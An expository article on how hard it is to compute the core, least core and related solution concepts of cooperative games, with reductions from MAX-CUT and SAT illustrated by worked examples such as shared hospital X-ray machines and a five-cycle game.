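# Hardness of the least core and related solution concepts: reductions from SAT and MAX-CUT

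## Cooperative games, their solution concepts and what a hardness proof shows

Cooperative game theory studies players who can make binding agreements. It starts from what each group of players could earn, or would have to pay, by acting on its own, and asks how all the players together should divide the total. A solution concept is a rule for picking out good divisions. Economists have proposed at least a dozen, and computer scientists have since studied how hard they are to compute. For several of the best known, no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which few researchers expect. The usual proof is a reduction, which translates a problem already known to be hard into a question about a game. Two common starting points are SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting a network in two so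 that as many links as possible run between the sides. The main example here is the least core, the set of divisions that minimize the most any group could gain by acting on its own.

### A game with an empty core

A cooperative game is a pair (N, v), where N is a set of n players and v is a function that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of N, with v(∅) = 0. The subsets are called coalitions, and N is the grand coalition. In a profit game, v(S) is what the members of S can earn without the others, and in a cost game it is what they would have to pay. For a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of players' shares, let x(S) be the sum of the shares of the players in S. An allocation is a vector x that divides v(N) among the players, so that x(N) = v(N).

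The dissatisfaction of a coalition S is what its members would gain by leaving, which is v(S) − x(S) in a profit game and x(S) − v(S) in a cost game. Much of the literature calls this quantity the excess. The core is the set of allocations under which no coalition has positive dissatisfaction.

*Cooperative Games* (Strass, 2024) gives an example in which three hospitals need X-ray machines. A small machine costs $5 million and can serve any two of them, and a large one costs $9 million and can serve all three. In the cost game, the cost in millions of dollars is 5 for one hospital or a pair and 9 for all three. In the profit game, v(S) is what the members of a coalition S save by sharing a machine instead of each buying their own: 0 for a single hospital, 10 − 5 = 5 for a pair, and 15 − 9 = 6 for all three.

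The core of this game is empty. In profit form, a core allocation would have to give every pair of hospitals at least 5, so the totals for the three pairs would have to sum to at least 15. But each hospital belongs to two pairs, so this sum counts every share twice and equals 2 × 6 = 12. However the hospitals split the 6, some pair does better by buying a small machine without the third hospital.

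### The least core

An empty core is common, and it gives no guidance about which allocation to choose. The least core always does. It is the set of optimal x in the following linear program, here in profit form:

minimise z  
subject to x(N) = v(N),  
x(S) ≥ v(S) − z for every coalition S other than ∅ and N.

In a cost game the last line becomes x(S) ≤ v(S) + z. The smallest possible z is the least core value. The linear program has n + 1 variables but 2ⁿ − 2 coalition constraints, which causes most of the difficulty in what follows.

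The program always has an optimal solution when there are at least two players. Any allocation is feasible once z is large enough, and z is bounded below because adding the single-player constraints gives v(N) ≥ Σ v({i}) − nz.

For the hospitals, adding the three pair constraints gives 12 ≥ 15 − 3z, so z is at least 1. The equal split (2, 2, 2) achieves z = 1, since each pair gets 4 where it could have had 5. It is the only allocation that does, because at z = 1 all three pair sums must equal 4. In cost form, each hospital pays 3, so a pair pays 6 for what it could buy at 5, and the least core value is again 1. The two values agree because, if a player who pays xᵢ counts v({i}) − xᵢ as its saving, every coalition's dissatisfaction is the same in both forms.

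When the core is empty, Schulz and Uhan (2013), in *Approximating the Least Core Value and Least Core of Cooperative Games*, interpret the least core value as the smallest penalty on breakaway coalitions that makes a stable allocation possible. They give the example of a regulator who wants several firms to share one polluting machine even though each firm would find it cheaper to have its own. In the hospital example, the penalty is $1 million. A regulator could instead pay the hospitals to stay together, but that costs more. Strass calculates that the subsidy would have to be $1.5 million, which is enough to bring each hospital's share to $2.5 million.

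Conventions for the least core value vary slightly. Schulz and Uhan let it be negative when some core allocation gives every nonempty proper coalition strictly more than its value. Chen, Shan and colleagues (2018), in *Coreness of Cooperative Games with Truncated Submodular Profit Functions*, count negative dissatisfaction as zero and require non-negative shares. Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games*, maximise the smallest surplus x(S) − v(S), which reverses the sign.

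The relative least core value measures a coalition's dissatisfaction as a proportion of what it could earn. It is the smallest r for which some allocation satisfies x(S) ≥ (1 − r)v(S) for every S. For the hospitals, the pair constraints now give 12 ≥ 15(1 − r), so r = 1/5, and every pair gets at least 80 per cent of what it could earn. Aziz and Csáji (2026), in *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games*, defend ratios with an example in which one coalition gets 90 when it could earn 100 and another gets 1/2 when it could earn 1. An absolute measure gives priority to the first coalition, which is 10 short, while a ratio gives priority to the second, which lost half its value. They also point out that, in a kidney exchange between countries, a guarantee of "at most two transplants fewer" is negligible for a large coalition but decisive for a small one.

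The function v is submodular if a player's marginal contribution shrinks as the coalition it joins grows, and supermodular if the contribution grows. Submodular costs favour cooperation, and a game with them always has a non-empty core. Supermodular costs arise from congestion, and a game with them has an empty core unless each player adds a fixed amount to every coalition. The hospital costs are neither submodular nor supermodular, because the first hospital adds 5, the second adds nothing and the third adds 4.

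Solution concepts can be divided into two types. Stability-type concepts concern whether anyone would deviate. They include the core and the kernel, which balances the claims of each pair of players against each other. Value-type concepts give a number or a share. They include the least core value and the Shapley value, which is a player's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival. For a stability-type concept, the natural computational questions are whether a given allocation qualifies and whether any allocation does. For a value-type concept, the task is to compute the number exactly or approximately. The least core has features of both types because it is a set of allocations with a number attached, and finding an allocation can differ in difficulty from computing the number. In a class of scheduling games that Schulz and Uhan discuss, a fast algorithm finds an allocation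 in the least core, but computing the least core value is NP-hard.

### How the game is written down

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time against the length of its input, so the format in which a game is given affects whether a problem counts as hard. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, point out that if the input is a table of all 2ⁿ coalition values, an algorithm can go through every coalition in time polynomial in the length of the table. The linear program for the core then has about as many constraints as the table has entries, and standard methods solve it in polynomial time. Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008), in *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set*, call complexity questions in this format "artificially" trivial. The format is also impractical for large games, since a table for 30 players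 has more than a billion entries.

Real games usually have a shorter description. Deng and Papadimitriou used graph games, in which the players are the nodes of a graph with weighted edges and v(S) is the total weight of the edges inside S. Their example is a group of cities that share the income from the highways between them. At most n(n − 1)/2 weights determine all 2ⁿ values. In a four-player example from Greco and colleagues, five weights determine sixteen coalition values. One coalition of three players has edges of weight 3, 2 and −1, so it is worth 4.

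Logical formulas are another compact format. In a marginal contribution net, due to Ieong and Shoham, the game is a list of rules, each with a pattern of players who must be present or absent and a number to add when the pattern holds. The hospital game needs four rules, of which three each add 5 when a particular pair is present and the fourth subtracts 9 when all three hospitals are present. The grand coalition then gets 15 − 9 = 6. No graph game could produce these values, because it would need an edge of weight 5 between every two hospitals, which would make the three together worth 15.

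The most permissive format is a value oracle, a subroutine that returns v(S) for any S the algorithm submits. The algorithm's complexity is the number of calls it makes plus any other work it does. Theorists use oracles for classes such as the submodular functions, whose members generally have no short description.

A hardness result for a narrow format also holds for broader formats that include it. For example, each edge of a graph game can be written as one rule of a marginal contribution net, so a problem that is hard for graph games is also hard for nets. An algorithm that exploits the structure of graphs, however, may be useless for a game given by arbitrary rules.

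### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. If an allocation x is not in the core, some coalition S has x(S) < v(S), and anyone who can evaluate v can verify that. For the hospitals and the split (2, 2, 2), the coalition {1, 2} is such a certificate. Core membership, the problem of deciding whether x lies in the core, is therefore in coNP for any format in which v(S) is quick to compute. A certificate that x does lie in the core is much harder to imagine, since it would have to rule out x(S) < v(S) for all 2ⁿ coalitions.

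SAT is the standard problem in NP. Its input is a Boolean formula in clause form, an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of variables or negated variables. An example is

(p or q) and (not p or q) and (not p or not q).

Setting p false and q true satisfies all three clauses, and that assignment is the certificate. Adding a fourth clause, (p or not q), makes the formula unsatisfiable, because each of the four possible assignments violates exactly one clause.

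In MAX-CUT the input is a graph, possibly with non-negative weights on its edges, and a cut is a split of the nodes into two sides. The task is to maximise the number, or total weight, of the edges that cross between the sides. In a triangle the maximum is 2, because two of the three nodes must share a side and the edge between them does not cross. In the yes-or-no version, the input also includes a target K, and the task is to decide whether some cut has weight at least K. For the triangle the answer is yes at K = 2 and no at K = 3.

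A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. SAT and MAX-CUT are both NP-complete, so we can prove that a problem about games is NP-hard by reducing either one to it. This means building from each formula or graph a game whose solution gives the answer. A reduction in the other direction, from games to SAT, would show only that SAT solvers can handle games. Problems whose output is a number can also be NP-hard. For example, computing the least core value is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would let us decide SAT quickly.

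If P differs from NP, a hardness proof rules out any method that solves every game in an infinite family in polynomial time. The proof concerns how running time grows with the size of the game, so it has no bearing on how difficult any single game is. The hospitals' least core, for example, took one line to work out.

NP-hardness can also depend on how large the numbers in the input are. An algorithm is pseudo-polynomial if its running time is polynomial in the values of those numbers but not in their length. A 40-digit number takes little space to store but has a very large value, so such an algorithm can be too slow for large numbers but may work well for small ones. A problem is weakly NP-hard if it is NP-hard but has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. It is strongly NP-hard if it stays NP-hard even when every number in the input is at most a polynomial in the input's length.

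Computing the least core of a weighted voting game is weakly NP-hard. Each player in such a game has a weight, and a coalition is worth 1 if its weights add up to at least a quota and 0 otherwise. *On the Computational Complexity of Weighted Voting Games*, by Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues, studies the core, the least core and the nucleolus, which refines the least core to a single allocation. The least core is NP-hard to compute, but only when the weights can be very large. *Pseudo Polynomial Size LP Formulation for Calculating the Least Core Value* (2021) replaces the exponentially large linear program with one of size on the order of nW, where W is the sum of all the weights. A commercial solver can then find a least core allocation for practical voting games in a few seconds. Games with supermodular costs have no pseudo-polynomial algorithm for the least core value unless P = NP, because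 computing it is strongly NP-hard. SAT contains no numbers, and MAX-CUT is NP-complete even when every edge has weight 1, so a reduction from either proves strong hardness as long as it keeps the numbers in the game small.

### Finding the most dissatisfied coalition

A linear program can have exponentially many constraints and still be easy to solve, because the ellipsoid method never needs the full list. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain an optimal solution, and tests the centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method uses that constraint to decide which half of the ellipsoid to discard. If the centre is feasible, it discards the half with worse objective values. It then encloses what remains in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats, reaching the optimum after polynomially many rounds. The method only needs a way to solve the separation problem, which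 is to confirm that a candidate (x, z) is feasible or find a constraint it violates. For the least core, this means finding the coalition with the largest dissatisfaction under x. If that dissatisfaction is at most z, every constraint holds. Otherwise, that coalition's constraint is violated. For example, if the first hospital receives all 6 and z = 0, the most dissatisfied coalition is the other two, with a dissatisfaction of 5, so the method cuts the ellipsoid using their constraint, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 5 − z.

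The least core can be computed in polynomial time whenever the most dissatisfied coalition can be found in polynomial time. Maggiorano and colleagues describe the classic example, convex games, which are profit games with supermodular v. In these games x(S) − v(S) is a submodular function of S, so it can be minimised in polynomial time. To exclude the empty and grand coalitions, one runs the minimisation once for each pair of players i and j, over coalitions that contain i and exclude j. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) applies the same principle stage by stage to compute the nucleolus. The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, and *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) notes that people often prefer constraint generation, which solves a small linear program, adds a violated constraint and solves again. Constraint generation has no polynomial-time guarantee, and it also depends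 on finding an under-compensated coalition.

For many compact games, finding that coalition is itself NP-hard. *Cooperative Games with Bounded Dependency Degree* (2017) gives a family in which every player interacts with only a few others and the separation problem is still NP-hard. This does not by itself prove that the least core value of such games is hard to compute, because the ellipsoid method is only one way to find the optimum, and a special argument might give the optimal value without a way to check arbitrary candidates. Chen and colleagues proved that the linear program for the relative least core value of their games has no polynomial-time separation algorithm unless P = NP. They acknowledged that this left open the complexity of computing the value itself, and they needed a separate reduction from SAT to show that computing it is NP-hard.

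### Why economists care, and the worst-case reply

Schulz and Uhan credit Megiddo with first proposing computational complexity as a way to judge solution concepts, and Deng and Papadimitriou with developing the idea. Deng and Papadimitriou see "something obviously unfair about a concept of 'fairness' that requires a supercomputer" to test. Their more serious argument rests on bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's thesis that real economic agents have limited resources for reasoning. Solution concepts are supposed to guide or predict what such agents do, and a concept is poorly suited to either purpose if no feasible computation can find the division it recommends or check a proposed one. Theorists still apply this test, including well outside cooperative games. In *The computational intractability of not worst-responding*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) weaken Nash equilibrium so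 that players need only avoid their worst responses, and find that the weaker concept is as intractable as pure Nash equilibrium.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the games people actually play may still be easy. Deng and Papadimitriou partly concede this, writing that their results are informative only to the extent that graph games are representative. Some experiments also support it. In *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2024) approximated the least core of 2,500 random voting games with 100 players each, where the linear program has about 2¹⁰⁰ constraints. They also studied random graph games with 32 players.

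These experiments support the reply less than they seem to. Gemp and colleagues could not compute the true error on the 100-player games, so they estimated each allocation's largest dissatisfaction from a sample of 50,000 coalitions. A sample can miss the most dissatisfied coalition, so the estimate can be too low but never too high, and finding that coalition is the separation problem itself. The voting games were also of a kind that is only weakly hard. Their weights were random whole numbers from 1 to 100, which add up to about 5,000 on average. For such a game, the formulation in *Pseudo Polynomial Size LP Formulation for Calculating the Least Core Value* would need on the order of half a million variables and constraints, which is large but far below 2¹⁰⁰. The random graph games are a better test, because the hardness of graph games does not depend on huge weights. However, they have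 only 32 players, and nobody has shown that random weights resemble those in real games between cities or firms.

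## MAX-CUT and the core of games played on graphs

Deng and Papadimitriou made the first systematic study of how hard solution concepts are to compute, mainly for graph games. Reductions from MAX-CUT show that it is hard to decide whether the core of such a game is empty and whether it contains a given allocation.

The difficulty depends on negative edge weights. In the highway example, a negative weight represents a road that costs more to maintain than it brings in. UPC's lecture slides *Cooperative Game Theory* (2026) interpret the weights as friendships and enmities, so a player gains from sharing a coalition with friends and loses from sharing one with enemies.

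### Splitting every edge in half

Write w(i, j) for the weight of the edge between players i and j, with w(i, j) = 0 if there is none. Let φ be the allocation that splits each edge's weight equally between its two ends:

φᵢ = ½ Σⱼ w(i, j).

The shares add up to v(N), because each edge's weight is split equally between its two ends. Deng and Papadimitriou prove that φ is the Shapley value by summing over coalitions. UPC gives a shorter proof by writing the game as a sum of one-edge games. In a one-edge game, only the two ends contribute anything, and they are interchangeable, so each gets half. The Shapley value of a sum of games is the sum of their Shapley values, so the formula follows.

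Now compare φ(S) with v(S) for some coalition S. An edge inside S pays both halves to members of S, so it adds its full weight to φ(S), just as it does to v(S). An edge with no end in S adds nothing to either. An edge with exactly one end in S adds half its weight to φ(S) and nothing to v(S). If cut(S) is the total weight of the edges between S and the other players, then

φ(S) − v(S) = ½ cut(S).

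A coalition is therefore dissatisfied with φ exactly when the cut around it has negative weight.

In a game with three cities, the road between cities 1 and 2 earns 3, the road between 1 and 3 earns 2, and the road between 2 and 3 loses 1. Then v(N) = 4 and φ = (2.5, 1, 0.5). The cuts around the single cities weigh 5, 2 and 1, so φ is in the core. If the road between 2 and 3 loses 4 instead, then v(N) = 1, φ = (2.5, −0.5, −1), and the cut around city 3 weighs 2 − 4 = −2. Cities 1 and 2 together get 2 but could earn 3, and city 3 gets −1 but could have 0. Each side of the cut gets 1 less than it could on its own, which is half the absolute value of the cut's weight.

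### A coalition and its complement

Some other allocation might conceivably be in the core when φ is not, but in a graph game this never happens. Suppose x is in the core, and take any coalition S together with its complement N∖S, the players outside it. The core constraints of the two are

x(S) ≥ v(S) and x(N∖S) ≥ v(N∖S).

The left-hand sides add up to x(N) = v(N), so v(N) ≥ v(S) + v(N∖S). The right-hand side of this inequality counts every edge except those that run between S and N∖S, so

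v(N) − v(S) − v(N∖S) = cut(S) ≥ 0.

The core of a graph game is non-empty exactly when no cut has negative weight, and it then contains φ.

If every edge has non-negative weight, every cut does too, and the core is never empty. Deng and Papadimitriou also give a fast test of whether a given allocation x is in the core. They build a flow network in which each edge {i, j} receives up to w(i, j) units from a source and can pass them to i or j in any proportion, while each player i can send at most xᵢ to a sink. The allocation is in the core exactly when the network can carry all of v(N). Such a flow divides each edge's weight between its two endpoints so that every player i receives exactly xᵢ. The weight of an edge inside a coalition S goes only to members of S, so x(S) ≥ v(S). If the network cannot carry v(N), a minimum cut of the network identifies a coalition that receives less than it could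 earn.

In the three-city game, the roads earn 3, 2 and 1, so v(N) = 6. The allocation (5, 1, 0) passes because city 1 can take all the income from its two roads and city 2 all the income from the third. The allocation (6, 0, 0) fails because only 5 units can flow. The missing unit is the dissatisfaction of the coalition of cities 2 and 3. Li and Conitzer (2014) observe in *Complexity of Stability-based Solution Concepts in Multi-issue and MC-net Cooperative Games* that the shortfall always equals the largest dissatisfaction of any coalition, so the same computation finds the most dissatisfied coalition and can be used to compute a least core allocation.

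### The reduction

With mixed signs, looking for a negative cut means minimising a sum of positive and negative terms. If we give the edges of a MAX-CUT instance negative weights, its heaviest cut becomes the lightest. But every cut that contains an edge is then negative, so the core is trivially empty and this step alone is not a reduction. MAX-CUT compares cuts with a target K, whereas the core question compares them with zero, so Deng and Papadimitriou's construction adds two nodes that shift the threshold from K to zero.

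Start with a graph G on n nodes, with non-negative integer weights c(i, j) that sum to C, and a target K. Build a new graph as follows:

- Give each edge {i, j} of G the weight −c(i, j).
- Add two nodes s and t, and join each of them to every node of G by an edge of weight C.
- Join s and t by an edge of weight K − nC.

If a cut leaves s and t on the same side and m ≥ 1 nodes of G on the other, it contains 2m edges of weight C. The edges of G can subtract at most C in total, so the cut's weight is at least 2mC − C, which is never negative.

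If a cut separates s from t, each node of G is on the same side as one of them and separated from the other, so the cut contains exactly n edges of weight C. Together with the edge st, they contribute nC + (K − nC) = K. The remaining edges in the cut form a cut of G. If its weight in G is c, the whole cut weighs K − c, which is negative exactly when c > K.

So the graph game on the new graph has an empty core if and only if G has a cut of weight greater than K. The last line of the published proof has "at least K" instead of "greater than K". This error doesn't affect the hardness result, because with integer weights a cut weighs at least K exactly when it weighs more than K − 1. If every edge of G has weight 1, no number in the construction exceeds about n³, so the problem is strongly NP-hard.

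For example, let G be a triangle with nodes 1, 2 and 3 and edges of weight 1, so n = 3 and C = 3. The new graph has three edges of weight −1, six of weight 3, and the edge st of weight K − 9. Cuts that keep s and t together weigh 4, 10 or 18 when one, two or three triangle nodes, respectively, are on the other side. A cut that separates s from t weighs K if all three triangle nodes are on the same side and K − 2 otherwise.

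With K = 2, no cut is negative. The half-and-half allocation gives 2 to each node of the triangle and 1 each to s and t, which adds up to v(N) = 8 and is in the core. With K = 1, the edge st has weight −8 and v(N) = 7. The coalition {s, 1} can earn 3 and the coalition {2, 3, t} can earn 5, so a core allocation would have to give them 8 in total. This is more than v(N), so the core is empty. Both results are correct because the maximum cut of a triangle is 2, which exceeds K only when K = 1.

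### Emptiness, membership and the ε-core

Deciding whether a graph game has an empty core is NP-complete. A reduction from MAX-CUT proves hardness. The problem is in NP because a negative cut certifies that the core is empty, and we can check the cut by adding up the weights of its edges. Deciding whether the core is non-empty is therefore coNP-complete.

The core of a graph game is empty exactly when the Shapley value φ lies outside it. Deciding whether a given allocation is outside the core is therefore also NP-complete, and deciding whether it is in the core is coNP-complete. Both results hold even when the allocation is φ, so deciding whether φ is in the core is as hard as MAX-CUT, although computing φ takes about n² additions.

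The ε-core relaxes the core constraints to x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S. Adding the constraints for S and N∖S gives cut(S) ≥ −2ε. Conversely, if every cut meets this bound, φ is in the ε-core, because φ(S) − v(S) = ½ cut(S) ≥ −ε. So the ε-core is non-empty exactly when no cut weighs less than −2ε. In the triangle instance with K = 1, the lightest cut weighs −1, so the smallest ε for which the ε-core is non-empty is ½.

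The reduction for the ε-core needs no extra nodes, because ε can encode the target K. If the edges of G have weights −c(i, j) and ε = K/2, the ε-core is empty exactly when G has a cut of weight greater than K. Finding the smallest ε for which the ε-core is nonempty is therefore NP-hard. When all edges have the same negative weight, this ε is proportional to the size of the maximum cut. Deng and Papadimitriou state the same result for the weak ε-core, where the tolerance is ε for each member of the coalition.

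| Question about a graph game | Negative weights allowed | No negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Is the core empty? | NP-complete | never |
| Is x outside the core? | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Is the ε-core empty? | NP-complete | never |
| Is x outside the ε-core? | NP-complete | polynomial time |

In other families, testing membership in the core can be harder than deciding whether the core is empty. In a minimum-cost spanning tree game, players share the cost of the cheapest network that connects them all to a common supplier. The core is never empty, but deciding whether a given allocation lies outside it is NP-hard. *Core stability recognition for minimum-cost spanning tree games* (2026) proves that this remains true on graphs that are close to planar, meaning they can almost be drawn without crossing edges. Li and Conitzer point out that the reverse cannot happen. A fast membership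 test solves the separation problem for the core, so the ellipsoid method can use it to decide emptiness.

### Which negative edges cause the difficulty

Graph games with only a few negative edges are easy, and the arrangement of those edges matters as well as their number. *Easy and difficult objective functions for max cut* (McCormick, Rao and Rinaldi, 2002) locates the boundary between easy and hard cases almost exactly, using the size of the largest set of negative edges in which no two share a node. If this size grows no faster than log n, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the lightest cut and so decides whether the core is empty. If it grows like a fixed root of n, finding the lightest cut is strongly NP-hard.

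The algorithm takes a set of O(log n) nodes that touches every negative edge and tries every way of dividing the set between the two sides. Because the set is so small, there are only polynomially many divisions. For each one, the algorithm merges the set's nodes on one side into a node s and those on the other into a node t, so every negative edge now touches s or t. A cut that separates s from t contains exactly one of the edges from a third node i to s and t, so adding the same constant to both edges raises the weight of every such cut equally. A large enough constant removes the negative weights, and an ordinary maximum-flow computation then finds the minimum cut. Deng and Papadimitriou's reduction relies on the same fact when it cancels nC.

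To prove hardness, McCormick and colleagues reduce from the problem of finding a truth assignment that satisfies as few two-literal clauses as possible. They join each variable's node to its negation's node by a strongly negative edge, and no two of these edges share a node. The minimum-weight cut separates every such pair and so defines a truth assignment. The target in their problem is negative, but adding s and t as before shifts it to zero and creates only one new negative edge, st. Deciding whether the core is empty is therefore strongly NP-hard even when every player has at most one enemy.

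The shape of the graph can also make the problem easy. MAX-CUT can be solved in polynomial time on planar graphs, so core emptiness is easy to decide for a highway network without flyovers, no matter how many of its roads lose money. Greco and colleagues cite Ieong and Shoham's result that both core questions can be answered in polynomial time on graphs of bounded treewidth, which resemble trees.

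### Games in which merging never hurts

A negative cut means that v(S) + v(N∖S) > v(N), so the two sides earn more apart than together. The core of a graph game is therefore empty only when the players would gain by splitting up. This limits what the reduction shows about fairness, since nobody would expect a stable division of v(N) when the grand coalition should not form. Economists often assume that games are superadditive, meaning that two disjoint coalitions never lose by merging. Li and Conitzer note that a graph game is superadditive only if it has no negative edge, and then its core is never empty. The MAX-CUT reduction thus leaves open whether emptiness is hard to decide for superadditive games in general.

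The hospital game is superadditive. A pair and the third hospital save 5 + 0 separately, less than the 6 they save together, so comparing v(N) with the values of a coalition and its complement cannot prove that the core is empty. The proof needed all three pairs, each with weight ½, for a total of 7.5. Such a proof exists whenever the core is empty, by the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. For games with non-negative values, it consists of non-negative weights on coalitions such that the coalitions containing any one player have total weight at most 1 and the weighted sum of coalition values exceeds v(N). In a superadditive game, some weights must be fractions, because if they were all 0 or 1, the chosen coalitions would be disjoint and their total value could not exceed v(N).

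Li and Conitzer proved that emptiness is NP-complete for superadditive games too, by a reduction from VERTEX-COVER, the problem of deciding whether some set of at most k nodes touches every edge of a graph. The players are the graph's n nodes and five auxiliary players, a₀ to a₄. A coalition that contains {a₀, a₁, a₃} or {a₀, a₂, a₄} earns 1 for every edge its nodes touch. A coalition that contains neither trio earns a small amount per node if it contains {a₁, a₂} or {a₃, a₄}. The grand coalition also receives a bonus.

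Li and Conitzer use four coalitions to prove that the core is empty if a set T of at most k nodes touches every edge. Two combine a trio with T, and the other two combine a pair with the nodes outside T. Every player belongs to exactly two of the four, so each coalition can have weight ½. Li and Conitzer set the bonus slightly too low for v(N) to match the weighted total. They also prove that the core is non-empty when no such set exists.

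A certificate with fractional weights needs to list only n coalitions, because a linear program with one constraint per player has an optimal solution with at most n positive weights. Greco and colleagues proved that core non-emptiness is in coNP for every compact format in which v can be computed quickly. Ieong and Shoham had left this open for marginal contribution nets, because the obvious certificate assigns a weight to each of exponentially many coalitions.

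The classification can change when v is hard to compute. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a coalition earns the value of its best matching (a set of edges that share no endpoints), with penalties for using certain pairs of edges together. The paper reduces a form of SAT to this game so that the core is non-empty exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Non-emptiness is therefore NP-hard, whereas in graph games emptiness is NP-hard. The paper also defines a maximum cut game, in which v(S) is the weight of the heaviest cut with one side inside S. Computing v(N) in that game is MAX-CUT, but deciding whether the core is empty is trivial. The two ends of any edge with positive weight can each claim its full weight, so the core is empty unless the graph has no edges.

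## The least core value as the size of a maximum cut

In a graph game where every edge has weight −2, the smallest ε for which the ε-core is non-empty equals the size of the graph's maximum cut. Reversing the signs gives a cost game in which each edge has cost 2 and this ε is the least core value. Schulz and Uhan (2010) use this game in *Sharing Supermodular Costs* to prove that the least core value is hard to compute when costs are supermodular. They had circulated the result in 2007, and Uhan (2008) gives the full proof in *Algorithmic and Game-Theoretic Perspectives on Scheduling*. Researchers had already studied how hard it is to find an allocation in the least core, but Uhan remarks that theorists had largely ignored the least core value.

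### A cost for every pair of neighbours

Take a graph G whose nodes are the players. Write in(S) for the number of edges with both ends in S, and cut(S) for the number with exactly one end in S. The cost of a coalition is

v(S) = 2 · in(S).

We can think of the players as firms and the edges as pairs of firms that interfere with each other. When both firms in a pair are in the same coalition, each loses 1. A firm that joins a coalition S therefore adds twice the number of its neighbours in S to the total cost. That number can only grow as S grows, so the costs are supermodular. The theorem is that the least core value of this game equals the number of edges in a maximum cut of G.

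One half of the proof is an allocation that does this well. Let each player pay its degree, which is the number of edges it touches. This splits each edge's cost of 2 equally between its two ends, like the half-and-half shares of the previous section, and the same count of edges gives

x(S) − v(S) = cut(S).

The largest dissatisfaction is therefore the size of the maximum cut.

The other half shows that no allocation does better. Adding the least core constraints for any coalition S and its complement, as in the proof about the core of graph games, gives

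2z ≥ v(N) − v(S) − v(N∖S) = 2 · cut(S).

Since S was arbitrary, z is at least the size of the maximum cut.

A polynomial-time algorithm for the least core value of supermodular cost games would therefore solve MAX-CUT. No coalition costs more than v(N), which is at most n(n − 1), so the problem is strongly NP-hard. A list of edges describes the whole game and v(S) can be found by counting, so the hardness does not come from how the game is represented.

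Unlike Deng and Papadimitriou's reduction to core emptiness, this one needs no auxiliary nodes or target K. The core is empty whenever G has an edge, so the hard part is computing how much the best allocation violates the core constraints. Since the two optima are equal, limits on approximating MAX-CUT also apply to the least core value. Schulz and Uhan use this to rule out any approximation factor below 17/16.

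### The five-cycle

Let G be a cycle on players 1 to 5. It has five edges, v(N) = 10, and every player pays 2. Up to rotation, there are six kinds of coalition to check.

| Coalition | Pays | Would cost alone | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two neighbours | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two players who are not neighbours | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Three in a row | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Two neighbours and the player opposite them | 6 | 2 | 4 |
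| Four players | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The largest dissatisfaction is 4. For example, players 1 and 3 together pay 4, although they would cost nothing by themselves. The maximum cut is also 4. It cannot contain all five edges, because the two sides would have to alternate around a cycle of odd length.

No other allocation does better, because adding the constraints for {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5} gives 10 ≤ 0 + 2 + 2z, so z is at least 4. If z = 4, both constraints must hold with equality, so players 1 and 3 must pay a total of 4. The same is true of every other pair of non-neighbours. The only solution is for everyone to pay 2, so the least core is a single point.

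On a four-cycle, the least core is much larger. The total cost is 8 and the maximum cut contains all four edges, so the least core value is 4. Charging each player their degree always gives an allocation in the least core. Here every degree is 2, but the shares (4, 2, 0, 2) also leave no coalition with a dissatisfaction above 4, so they are in the least core too. Under these shares, player 1 pays 4 and player 3 pays nothing, although their positions are identical.

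### Influencers who reach the same people

Chen and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for profits. Their players are influential people in a social network who sell their joint reach to advertisers. In the general model, a message passes along each link with some probability, and a coalition earns nothing until its expected reach passes a threshold. For this reduction they set every probability to 1 and the threshold to 0, so a coalition's profit equals the number of people it reaches.

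Starting from a graph G, they make each node an influencer and each edge a person whom both of its endpoints can reach. Each of these people then passes the message to one more person, whom nobody else contacts. An edge that touches S is thus worth 2 to S, whether one or both of its ends are in S:

profit of S = 2 · (in(S) + cut(S)).

The profits are submodular, because a newcomer adds nothing by reaching people whom the coalition already reaches.

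If each influencer receives its degree, the coalition S gets 2 · in(S) + cut(S), which is cut(S) less than it could earn. The lower bound again comes from adding the constraints for S and its complement. Both coalitions reach the people on the cut edges, so their separate profits add up to v(N) + 2 · cut(S), and z must be at least cut(S). The requirement that shares be non-negative changes nothing, since the degrees satisfy it and the lower bound doesn't depend on it. The second layer of people serves only to make the least core value equal to the maximum cut rather than half of it.

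On the five-cycle, all the influencers together reach ten people, and each receives 2. Influencers 1 and 3 touch four edges and reach eight people, but together receive 4. Influencers 2, 4 and 5 reach all ten people and together receive 6. Both coalitions have a dissatisfaction of 4.

### The two games are duals

The dual of a cost game v is the profit game

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S).

v*(S) is the extra cost that S adds when it joins all the other players. In Schulz and Uhan's game, this is twice the total number of edges minus twice the number with no endpoint in S, which equals twice the number of edges that touch S. This is also the influencers' profit.

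Duality preserves the least core because it swaps each coalition with its complement. If the shares x stay the same, the dissatisfaction of N∖S in the profit game is

v*(N∖S) − x(N∖S) = (v(N) − v(S)) − (v(N) − x(S)) = x(S) − v(S),

which is the dissatisfaction of S in the cost game. The two linear programs have the same constraints, listed in a different order, so they have the same optimal allocations and the same optimal value. The reductions are therefore one argument. In the five-cycle, the complaint of players 1 and 3 about their costs is the complaint of players 2, 4 and 5 about their profits.

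This works for any cost game. Because the dual of a supermodular function is submodular, hardness for supermodular costs implies hardness for submodular profits. Schulz and Uhan also observe that their approximation results carry over from one class to the other.

### Two changes that make the value easy

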